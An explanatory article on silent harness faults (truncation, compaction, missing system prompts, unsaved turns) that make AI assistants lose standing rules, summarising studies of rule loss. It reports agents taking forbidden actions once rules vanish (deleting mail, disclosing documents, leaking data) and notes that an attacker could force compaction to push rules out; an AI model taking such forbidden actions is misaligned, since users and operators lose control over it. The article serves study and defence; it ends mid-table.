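# Infrastructure faults that silently change how an AI assistant behaves during a conversation

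## How each request to an assistant is assembled, and what counts as a silent fault

An AI assistant consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and the software around it. That software collects the user's messages, adds instructions and data, sends everything to the model, carries out any action the model's output calls for, and shows the user a reply. Engineers call this software the harness, and some papers call it a scaffold. The company or developer that builds and runs the assistant is its operator, and often a different company trained the model. During a conversation, the model receives only the text and settings that the harness sends. If the harness leaves something out or passes on something wrong, the model usually still produces a fluent reply and the user sees no error message, which makes the failure a silent fault.

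Suppose an assistant can search, archive, delete and send a user's email. At the start of a session, the user tells it not to delete anything without approval. This is a standing instruction, a rule given once that should hold for the rest of the session. Two hours and several hundred emails later, the user asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters. Whether it asks for approval first depends largely on whether the instruction is still in the text that reaches the model. An agent has deleted mail from a real inbox after losing such a rule.

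### Why the harness rebuilds the request every time

A language model keeps no record of a conversation between replies. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state calls each request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its developer interface works the same way, so a harness that uses it always sends the full history. A developer can also write assistant turns that the model never produced and send them as history, and the model has no copy of the conversation to compare them with.

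Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, but the model still needs the whole text each time. Cortaxiom (2026), a developer on Microsoft's support forum, asked whether a stored system prompt of 19,000 tokens would be billed again on every follow-up request. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text and companies bill for it.) A volunteer moderator answered that the server puts all the earlier turns back into the model's input, where they count again. When a developer links a new request to a stored response, the instructions that accompanied the earlier response do not carry over, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. An operator who assumes that they do will run the second turn of every conversation without them.

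### The parts of a request

The operator's instructions, or system prompt, come before the conversation. In the email example, they might cover tone, privacy and when to confirm a message before sending it. The tool definitions appear near them and give each tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments. Providers order these parts differently. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's server puts its own system message first, then the tools, then the instructions supplied by the Codex harness (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic puts the tools before the system prompt (Anthropic, *Prompt caching*). The tool list can change during a conversation because outside servers supply some of the tools and may announce a new list at any time.

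Memories come next. These are notes from earlier sessions that the harness looks up and inserts, usually up to a limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever comes first, so a note further down does not load at the start of a session.

The conversation history follows, including every user message, reply, tool call and tool result. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the harness may or may not send that reasoning back on later turns. Codex sends it back in encrypted form. With Claude, Anthropic's servers keep earlier reasoning by default for certain recent models and strip it out automatically for certain older ones, according to the company's *Context windows*. An operator who switches models can therefore change what the model receives without editing the harness.

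The latest tool results come at the end of the request. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the request and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that one user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. These results are the email assistant's only information about the mailbox. If a search fails and the mail service returns an empty list, the model receives the same result as if no mail had matched.

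Along with the text, the harness sends settings that specify which model should answer, how long the output may be, and how much reasoning to allow. A fault in these settings can leave the text of the request unchanged.

Most of a request is text the user did not write. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session with representative token counts. The harness loads about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instructions and 680 for memory notes. The user's prompt, which asks the agent to fix a login bug, adds 45 tokens. The first file the agent opens then adds 2,400.

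### Tokens, the context window and overflow

Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that its input, reasoning and reply can take up together. Anthropic's newest models have windows of a million tokens, and some of its older ones have windows of 200,000.

The conversation gets less than the advertised figure. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, a study of how rules get lost while a harness assembles a request, calculates the usable budget like this:

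usable budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

Fixed overhead covers the system text, the tool definitions and the final request; reserved output is the space set aside for the reply. Suppose the Claude Code session above runs on a 200,000-token model and reserves 32,000 tokens for the reply. If everything that loads at startup counts as overhead, about 160,000 tokens remain for the history.

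That is plenty for a short task. In recorded runs of customer-service and coding agents, Santos-Grueiro found that the history never filled more than about 11% of the space available to it. Long tasks can use far more. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used tests in which an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch or trains a small model, and a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. The request keeps growing because the harness resends the history at each step, and much of the growth is tool output. An email assistant that opens long threads and attachments could fill a window in an afternoon.

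When the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's servers reject the request with the error "prompt is too long", so overflow itself is not silent. To avoid that error, harnesses shorten the history before they send it, by truncation or compaction. Truncation removes part of the history, usually the oldest part; chat interfaces such as claude.ai may drop messages on a "first in, first out" basis. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. After either step the request fits and the server accepts it, whatever the harness removed. In the email example, the rule against deletion is among the oldest messages, so it would be among the first that truncation removes.

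### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

Some of an assistant's restraint comes from training and does not depend on the request. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the behaviour that training produces is present on every turn. For example, Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values, although it was not in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The document is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic published for that model.

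Other rules exist only as text in the context. Developers don't train a model on one firm's ban on email to outside addresses or one user's wish to approve deletions, so if that text is missing from a request, the assistant no longer has the rule.

This difference is separate from any difference in authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of adjustable defaults. That ranking determines which instruction wins when two conflict, but only among instructions the model receives, so an operator's rule that never arrives can't override a user's request.

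Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how much the location of a rule matters. The experiment used seven models and nine tasks, each ending in a request whose natural completion would break a rule. Five of the rules were specific to an organisation, such as a ban on external email or a $100 spending limit. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The violation rate was the share of runs in which the assistant did what the rule forbade. It was zero for every model when the rule was in view and 47% when no rule was stated. When the harness had compacted a history that contained the rule, the rate rose by 50 percentage points for the organisation-specific rules and by 6 points for the safety norms, which the models often followed without being told to.

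A rule's position in the request also mattered. In a smaller comparison, with three models and only the organisation-specific rules, Chen put the same rule in different places and then compacted the conversation. The violation rate did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was a memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

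A missing rule does not always lead to a forbidden act. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials on five models, some with the rule absent or damaged, and recorded no unsafe action. The final requests in those trials were neutral, whereas Chen's invited the violation. Losing a rule probably does the most harm when the task itself encourages what the rule forbade. "Clear out the old newsletters" is such a task, because deleting mail when the owner asks is normal service, and nothing in a model's general training would discourage it.

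### What makes a fault silent

A silent fault is a failure in the software around the model that meets three conditions: the model receives, or runs on, something other than what the operator designed or the user had reason to expect; the reply looks normal; and nobody tells the user. The definition doesn't require harm, because losing the same rule may matter in one session and not in another.

Researchers define silent faults differently depending on which part of the system they study. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) look at single tool results in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They say an API (an interface through which one program requests data from another) fails silently when it reports success but returns content that does not answer the request. They found such failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Ten of them ignored at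 least one misnamed search filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) defines a failure as silent if the server returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and every standard health check passes. This definition takes the service operator's perspective. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which works on the gateways that pass requests to several model providers. They found one such failure in their own stress tests. Two processes handling the same session each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, and the second save overwrote the first. Turns disappeared from later requests while the monitoring showed nothing unusual.

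*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the broadest definition, in which a fault is silent if an error signal exists somewhere but never reaches a human in a form they can act on. The paper studies 22 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu runs, which stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected news items, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The fault was silent because the user got an ordinary-looking digest. A test of whether the model received an error would have missed it, since the error text did reach the model. Some of Wu's other incidents, such as scheduled jobs that never ran, do not meet the three conditions because they involved no model reply.

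An outage fails the second condition because the request times out or the server returns an error, so everyone involved knows something is wrong. A disclosed product change fails the third. For instance, Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and publishes the retirement date and a recommended replacement. Partial notices are harder to classify. Claude Code shows the message "Conversation compacted" when it summarizes a session, but it does not show the summary on the screen. A user who reads the message knows the history is shorter but cannot tell whether a particular rule is still in it. If the rule is gone, the loss still counts as a silent fault, because the user knows only that the session was summarized.

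Infrastructure faults need no attacker, unlike prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page for the model to follow. Santos-Grueiro points out that routine logs and tool output can push a rule out of the request. An attacker can also cause the same loss on purpose, for example by sending enough text to force a compaction.

The table applies the definition to the email assistant. Most of these differences would not be visible in the chat window.

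| Fault | What the model should receive | What it receives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The whole session, starting with the rule against deletion | The recent messages only; the rule went with the oldest ones |
| Missing system prompt | The operator's instructions, including one to confirm any mail to outside addresses | The user's messages with no operator rules |
| Compaction | The rule in the user's own words | A summary of the newsletter clean-up that omits the rule |
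| Overwritten turn | A message in which the user exempts one newsletter | A history without that message |
| Memory not retrieved | A note that the user keeps everything from the accountant | No note |
| Faulty tool result | A list of newsletters more than a year old | A list of all newsletters, because the mail service ignored the date filter |
| Lost reasoning | The earlier working that explains why one thread should stay | The decision without the reason for it |
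| Changed settings or misrouted request | The full text, on the model and settings that the operator chose | The full text, on a different model or with less room for reasoning |

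## Truncated conversations and missing system prompts

The information an assistant loses through truncation depends on which part of the conversation the harness removes. In the email session, the rule against deletion is in the first message. Suppose the user also exempted one newsletter about halfway through, after dozens of mailbox searches.

### Ways of cutting a history

The simplest method drops the oldest messages until the rest fit, so it removes the rule against deletion first and the exemption later. A variant keeps a fixed number of recent messages, so a run of short exchanges can push the rule out while most of the window is still empty. OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant, counts user turns instead. According to *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, a walkthrough of the source code, it counts back from the newest message and cuts at the start of a user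 message. The remaining history then looks like a complete conversation because it doesn't start partway through an exchange.

Other methods remove the middle of the conversation and keep both ends. This preserves the rule if it falls within the opening that the harness keeps, but it removes the exemption. Chen compared the two approaches with a rule in the oldest turn. The assistant broke the rule in 38% of runs when the harness kept only recent turns, and in none when it kept both ends.

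OpenClaw also cuts the middle out of long tool results, keeping the end because error messages tend to appear there. When the request fills more than 30% of the context window, it reduces older results of more than 4,000 characters to their first 1,500 and last 1,500. A 20,000-character email thread would be cut to 3,000.

A harness can also clear old tool outputs while leaving the dialogue intact. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a server feature that developers can turn on to do this. By default, once a request passes 100,000 tokens, the server replaces the oldest tool results with short placeholders and keeps the last three. LangChain, a framework for building agents, uses the same defaults in its *ClearToolUsesEdit* component.

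This method keeps the user's messages, so the rule against deletion stays. It may remove a rule that the assistant read in a policy file, because the file's text is a tool result. To protect that text, the developer has to exempt the file-reading tool by name. The clearing happens on Anthropic's servers and leaves the operator's copy of the history complete, so an engineer who checks that copy will find the rule even if the model no longer receives it. The server's response includes the number of results and tokens cleared, which a harness can log.

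### A worked example

Take a model with a 128,000-token window. The system prompt uses 3,000 tokens, the tool definitions use 10,000, and the harness reserves 8,000 for the reply:

128,000 − 3,000 − 10,000 − 8,000 = 107,000

Suppose a turn (a user message plus the reply and tool results that follow) averages 1,500 tokens. The first 71 turns take up 106,500 tokens and fit. Turn 72 brings the total to 108,000, which doesn't fit, so turn 1 must be removed, along with any rule in it. With a million-token window and the same overheads, this happens at turn 653.

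Large tool results make the harness drop old turns sooner. After 60 such turns, the history holds 90,000 tokens. If the assistant then opens a 30,000-token attachment, the history is 13,000 tokens over budget, and the harness drops the nine oldest turns at once.

Some harnesses remove more of the conversation than they need to in order to save money. Providers charge less for the opening of a request when it matches the previous one, and every removal from the front changes that opening. *Class RealtimeTruncation* describes a setting in OpenAI's voice interface that lets a developer have the server trim the history to a fraction of the limit, so that the next cut comes later. If the harness in the example trimmed to 80% of its budget, it would remove turns 1 to 15 at turn 72.

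### Errors and silent cuts

For text conversations, OpenAI lets the developer choose what happens when a request is too long. By default, the request fails with an error, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the server drops items from the beginning of the conversation and answers normally. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an earlier description of the same setting, states that the server drops items from the middle. If an operator relied on that description and put standing rules in the first message, the server would now drop those rules first.

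The voice interface has the opposite default, so the server truncates the conversation unless the developer disables truncation. Open Responses is a specification meant to let several providers share one interface. Its *Reference Endpoints* defines "auto" as "Let the service decide how to truncate", so two services can both follow the definition and remove different messages.

Anthropic's servers always reject input that is too long for the context window, but input that fits may still leave too little room for the full reply. According to Anthropic, newer Claude models accept such a request and stop generating when the window is full, and the response includes a code indicating why it stopped. If the harness ignores the code, the user gets an answer that ends early with no explanation.

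The user may never see an error from the server, because the harness receives it first. The Strands Agents framework defines a specific error for context overflow and leaves the next step to the developer's code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles the rejection itself by retrying with a smaller limit on the reply, or by compacting the conversation if no reduction would make it fit.

Servers do not always behave as documented. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that automatic truncation cut a prompt of about 100,000 tokens to 72,000 on GPT-5.2, although another poster put the model's input limit at 272,000. A second developer reproduced the problem with a longer text, which shrank from 136,958 tokens to 72,002. When that developer split a text of similar length into two equal messages, all of it went through, so the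 limit seemed to apply to single messages. The token count was the only sign of the cut. A long contract pasted into one message could lose almost half its text this way.

### How a system prompt goes missing

Frameworks that keep the system prompt separate from the history protect it from most of these cuts. Santos-Grueiro measured the difference by replaying recordings of 90 customer-service tasks and five coding sessions through the context managers of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. A context manager decides which messages to keep. Because the recorded histories were short, the study simulated tighter budgets, in which the history took up between half and three times the available space. It then checked whether a rule was still in the text about to go to the model. No model ran in this part of the study.

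A rule in the protected system slot was always present, but the same rule in an early message often disappeared. AutoGen's token-limited manager kept it in 15% of cases when the history filled half the budget and in none when it filled three quarters. A buffer that held a fixed number of messages kept it in 16% of cases at every history size. Keeping both ends of the history preserved the rule in 43% of cases at half the budget and in none at three times the budget. This was much worse than Chen's result for the same approach, probably because the rule was early but not always inside the opening that the manager kept. OpenHands' rolling manager preserved the rule at three quarters of the budget but lost it in every case once the history reached the limit. Managers with no limit never lost the rule, but only because they exceeded the budget, which could cause an error on a real server.

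Code that trims long conversations can delete the system prompt if it treats the prompt as an ordinary message. For example, if the prompt is the first item in a list and the code keeps only the last 50 items, the prompt is deleted when the list reaches 51. From then on, the assistant relies on its training and whatever the recent conversation implies about its role.

Protected space can also run out. Santos-Grueiro tested a harness that re-sent the applicable rules each turn. In 25 of 48 simulated overloads, it went ahead with some of those rules missing. OpenClaw shortens instruction files that are too long, using 70% of the permitted length for the beginning of the file and 20% for the end. A rule in the middle may therefore be missing from even the first request.

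Sometimes the harness never sends the prompt because its developer expects the server to supply it. In the forum thread *Does prompt id persist across a conversation id in Responses API*, a developer had stored a prompt on OpenAI's platform and sent its identifier with only the first message. On later turns, the assistant drifted from its rules. Other users replied that the identifier must be sent with every request. The drift was gradual, perhaps because the first reply, written under the rules, stayed in the history as an example to follow.

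One reply suggested instead adding the rules as a message when creating the conversation. That message would be the oldest item, which is where automatic truncation starts.

The same omission can occur wherever software starts a fresh request. An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context. Unless the harness copies the operator's rules into that context, the sub-agent works without them. If a harness saves a session's messages but not its system prompt, it must reload the prompt when the user resumes. A bug in that step leaves the old conversation running without the rules. A new session can also start without them if the system prompt's file name is misspelled and the harness treats a missing file as an empty one.

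### Turns that are never saved

A conversation history can also have gaps because the software never stored part of it. During one ChatGPT incident affecting Plus, Pro, Business and Edu users, OpenAI reported failed or interrupted responses and warned that "some conversation turns may not be saved". The notice gave no cause or figures. An unsaved turn is harder to notice than a failed response because the message may still be on the screen when the user sends the next one.

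In *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a forum report about OpenAI's storage for agent conversations, a developer ran the same four-turn conversation on three models. With GPT-5.2, the stored conversation contained all four user messages and all four replies. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each reply disappeared from storage during the following turn, so only the last one remained. The developer got no error, and the missing replies were still visible in the platform's logs. This is one developer's report, but it includes the test script, so others can rerun it.

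Because the server rebuilds each request from storage, an assistant on the affected models would have received all of the user's messages but only the latest of its own answers. Suppose the email assistant listed the newsletters it planned to delete, answered an unrelated question, and then got the message "go ahead with the list". It would receive the approval without the list.

Santos-Grueiro describes a related failure called misbinding, in which a rule stays visible but the thing it refers to changes. For example, if the message that identified "those" is gone, "Leave those alone" can seem to refer to a different list that now comes just before it. The study found weaker evidence for misbinding than for outright loss.

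### What assistants do without the rule

The effect of the missing text varies by model. In Chen's runs with no stated rule, the violation rate ranged from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen also tested AutoGen's message buffer with a live model, DeepSeek-V4. The buffer dropped the rule, and the model took the forbidden action in all 20 runs.

Santos-Grueiro's 90 trials produced no unsafe actions, which seems to contradict this, but the result warrants caution. The requests were neutral, the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the trials, and the tool descriptions hinted indirectly at the rule in all 90. In separate runs, also with neutral requests, models from the GLM, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families disclosed documents when the rule was absent. On a cloud-administration task, only Qwen3 acted unsafely.

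These experiments concerned individual rules, but losing the system prompt removes all the operator's instructions at once, so the request contains fewer clues about what is missing.

### Rules that are present but underused

An assistant can also break a rule that is still in its request. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect developers call context rot. Context rot and truncation look alike to a user, because in both cases the assistant follows a rule early in the conversation and breaks it later. Fixing one can worsen the other. A larger context window postpones truncation but allows the long histories in which context rot occurs. Clearing old material keeps the request short but may remove a rule.

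Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 scripted debugging sessions. At turn 2, the assistant read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a chosen point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules. Sessions peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the policy was never truncated.

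Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, while Gemma 4 31B followed all the rules almost without exception. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation grows but keep following requirements. If so, an operator who monitors a required audit tag could see it in every reply long after the assistant has stopped following a prohibition.

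The data support a narrower conclusion, because Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models, and most of the decline concerns bullet points. In the same Mistral sessions, compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87% of summaries at every depth. Even at turn 5, Qwen included the required tag at the end of its responses less than half the time. How strongly a rule goes against a model's usual writing style may affect compliance as much as whether the rule is a prohibition.

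Extra tools lowered compliance further early in the conversation. Gamage added 20 definitions of cloud tools that the task did not need, totaling about 10,000 tokens. With these definitions, compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 50% rather than 73% for Mistral, and 10% rather than 60% for Qwen. An operator could cause a similar drop by connecting one more tool server, without changing the rules.

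The cause of the decline is uncertain. Gamage attributes it to dilution, meaning that the policy competes with more and more text for the model's attention. Failures did track the number of tokens rather than the number of turns. But in a control with two other models, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with neutral definitions of similar length. Length accounted for only 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the subject of the added text seems to matter too. Imitation is another possible cause, because a reply with bullet points stays in the history as an example for later replies. The experiment cannot separate this from dilution.

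All eight rules were about formatting, and the assistant read them in a file rather than in its system prompt. Gamage acknowledges that it is untested whether a ban on revealing passwords would decay at the same rate.

Chen tested whether length alone could explain the violations in the compaction experiments. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncut history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. Deletion is clearly the cause at that length, but the test does not show what would happen in a history as long as Gamage's.

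Safeguards learned in training can also weaken in long conversations, even though truncation cannot remove them. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated GPT-5 held up better in long conversations. Such a lapse can be hard to distinguish from truncation, because an interface that drops old messages may have dropped the one in which the user disclosed the danger. To find out which happened, someone would need a record of the request the model received.

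## Compaction: which instructions a summary loses

When a harness compacts a history, a rule survives only if the summarizing model includes it or the harness keeps the original wording.

### The procedure, step by step

The harness first needs a trigger. Writing α for a chosen fraction, it compacts when

length of history ≥ α × context window

Coding agents usually set α between 0.90 and 0.95, according to Salle and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* gives a default of 0.9 for Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. Other systems use a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000 for compaction on Anthropic's servers.

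The harness then sends the history to a summarizer, which is usually the model already doing the task. The summarizer may not receive all of it. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a cap of 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, the newest messages get half of the space, the user's older messages get a quarter, the oldest messages of any kind get a tenth, and samples of everything else fill the rest. When the user's older messages don't all fit, OpenClaw takes an evenly spaced selection of them. In the email session, the rule against deletion would probably be included because it is in the oldest message. The message exempting one newsletter, sent halfway through, could be skipped, and the summarizer would receive only a count of the omitted messages.

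The summarizer follows a prompt. Anthropic's default prompt covers anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention the user's rules. Developers can supply their own prompt, which replaces the default completely. The prompt in Pi, an open-source coding agent, has fixed headings for the summary, including one for constraints and preferences. OpenClaw uses the same prompt. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a summary as a prediction about what the session will need next. Such a summary is more likely to omit a rule that hasn't mattered yet. For example, the ban on deletion may not have come up during two hours of sorting mail.

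Compaction leaves some text unsummarized. The system prompt and tool definitions normally stay outside the history, and OpenClaw keeps up to about 20,000 tokens of recent messages by default. When Anthropic's servers compact at a token threshold, recent turns stay word for word only if the developer's code pauses the process and puts them back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer method in which the developer's code requests the summary and can limit it to older turns. Claude Code re-reads up to five recently modified files after compacting. It also has rules that load only when the agent opens a matching file. Anthropic warns that compaction replaces these rules with a summary, along with the rest of the history, and advises users to put lasting rules in the project's main instruction file.

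The next request contains the system prompt, the tools, the summary and any recent messages the harness kept. Claude Code also tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript. Operators can't check the result of OpenAI's version because the server returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI's *Compaction* describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

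When the context fills again, the summarizer works from the previous summary and the messages since then. According to OpenClaw's documentation, later compactions do not restore facts that no summary included, although the transcript on disk still holds them. If the summarizer times out during an automatic compaction and OpenClaw has no earlier summary to reuse, it removes the older messages without summarizing them. It notes how many it removed but adds no notice to the chat.

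### How much survives one compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a test suite called ConPACT. The suite has 15 standing instructions, three for each of five types: permitted actions, permitted information, working process, preferences between equally good options, and output format. For example, one allows the assistant to draft emails but never to send them, another requires a web search before every answer, and a third specifies metric units.

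The team added each instruction to the first user message of 50 histories, each about 100,000 tokens long. This gave 750 cases for each compaction method in each of three scenarios: ordinary chat, tool use and long research tasks. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened text still stated the instruction. A human checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

retention = cases in which the compacted history still states the instruction ÷ all cases

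Retention averaged 17%. The table gives the individual percentages, with the source of the summarization prompt in parentheses. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window, so the team tested it on histories of 220,000 tokens, with 300 cases per scenario.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
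| Gemma-4-E4B (Anthropic) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Pi) | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Anthropic) | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Pi) | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average doesn't represent any of these methods well. The first two don't write a summary at all. One simply truncates the text, and LLMLingua-2 uses a small model to delete individual tokens. Excluding these two raises the average to 23%. GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept nearly every instruction in the research scenario but hardly any in chat.

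Chat may have been hardest because the team built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with about 257 user messages in all. A summarizer had to keep the instruction through many changes of task, and could have treated it as part of a conversation that had ended, even though it began "For the rest of this session". But the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) also lost at least 80% of the instructions in the research histories, which mostly came from single, unbroken tasks.

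Retention measures whether the text survives. To measure whether the behaviour survives, Wang and colleagues gave a model a two-option question after each compaction, with one answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. Compliance is the share of questions with the compliant answer. Since a model with no instruction picks that answer about half the time, the team corrected for guessing:

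effective retention = (C − N) ÷ (R − N)

Effective retention is (C − N) ÷ (R − N), where C is the compliance rate after compaction, N is the rate with the full history but no instruction, and R is the rate when the instruction is restated right after the summary. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt in the tool-use scenario, C was 60.7%, N was 46.1% and R was 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore 14.6 ÷ 52.3, or about 28%, somewhat below the 36.3% of cases in which the instruction's text survived compaction.

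Small values of this measure mean little, since LLMLingua-2 scored 7.5% in the tool-use scenario despite keeping no instructions. The change in length could shift some answers by itself, because N comes from a history of 100,000 tokens and C from a text of a few hundred. Compaction also does not cause the whole shortfall. Compliance in the tool-use scenario was only 65% even with the instruction still in the full history, which is consistent with visible rules weakening in long contexts.

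### Length, position, wording and repetition

Summaries of longer histories lost more instructions. In the tool-use scenario, the best retention rates were around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew. The summaries themselves hardly grew. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token history. Across the suite, compaction shrank the 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182, which left little room for instructions unrelated to the current work.

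Summaries kept more of the instructions near the end of the history. The same model and prompt kept 36% of instructions in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. When the team halved the length of the histories, retention rose to 59% for the first message and barely changed for the last. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from the summarization prompt, which follows the history. People tend to state rules at the start of a session, where retention was lowest in the test.

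Stronger wording helped a little. Putting "This is an important constraint:" before the instruction raised retention in the tool-use scenario from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's prompt and from 24% to 38% with Pi's. Naming the scope ("For the rest of this session") helped less, and using both phrases added about one percentage point over using one. Repeating the instruction in different messages raised retention quickly up to about ten repetitions and stopped helping at around 30, but few users would repeat a rule that often.

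The summarization prompt made more difference. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the summarizer to preserve every session-level constraint raised retention in the chat scenario from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. A list of rules stored outside the summary did far better.

Instructions about working process survived least often overall. Preferences tended to survive most often, but gpt-oss-120b kept only 36% of them across the three scenarios, even with Pi's prompt.

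To address the objection that they had inserted these instructions into unrelated conversations, the researchers ran a second test on 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, paired with recordings of coding agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, compared with almost none in the main test, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked. In the team's simulated inbox, most summaries also lost the user's instruction to wait for approval.

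### Task scores and lost rules

Most of the summarizers in ConPACT were small open-weight models. Salle and colleagues tested larger commercial models on their long program-building and model-training tasks, and on reproducing machine-learning papers. They used one harness, OpenCode, and set it to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, the compaction threshold made no clear difference to task scores. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or above. The samples were small, with three papers and two runs for each setting, and the scores for training models varied too much to support a conclusion.

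When Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 reproduced papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell by about a quarter, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by about half, to 0.18. The difference might be because Haiku and Opus come from the same company. An operator who tests a cheap summarizer with one model can't assume that it will work with another. No alternative, including keeping a full copy of the history on disk, beat having each model summarize its own work. Removing earlier reasoning before the summary also lowered GPT-5.4's score.

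Summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. In the task of rebuilding a program, the first message contained three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the reference program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules. OpenCode's summarization prompt explicitly tells the model to include constraints that should persist, so the loss cannot be explained by a missing instruction.

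Across all compactions, summaries by Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus never omitted all three, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex did in 80% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules were present. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without knowing Sonnet's verdicts, and most of the disagreements were over rules that Sonnet had counted as kept and the researcher had not. The true losses may therefore be slightly larger.

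### What repeated compaction does

Each summary replaces the one before it, so losses can accumulate. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

A simple calculation shows how fast rules would disappear if every compaction were an independent draw with the same odds. The first summary kept 2.08 of the three rules, or 69.3%. If each later summary kept the same share of whatever remained, the number lost after *n* compactions would be

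3 × (1 − 0.693ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, this gives 3 × (1 − 0.026), or 2.92. The measured loss was much smaller.

| Compaction | Rules lost by the formula | Rules lost as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
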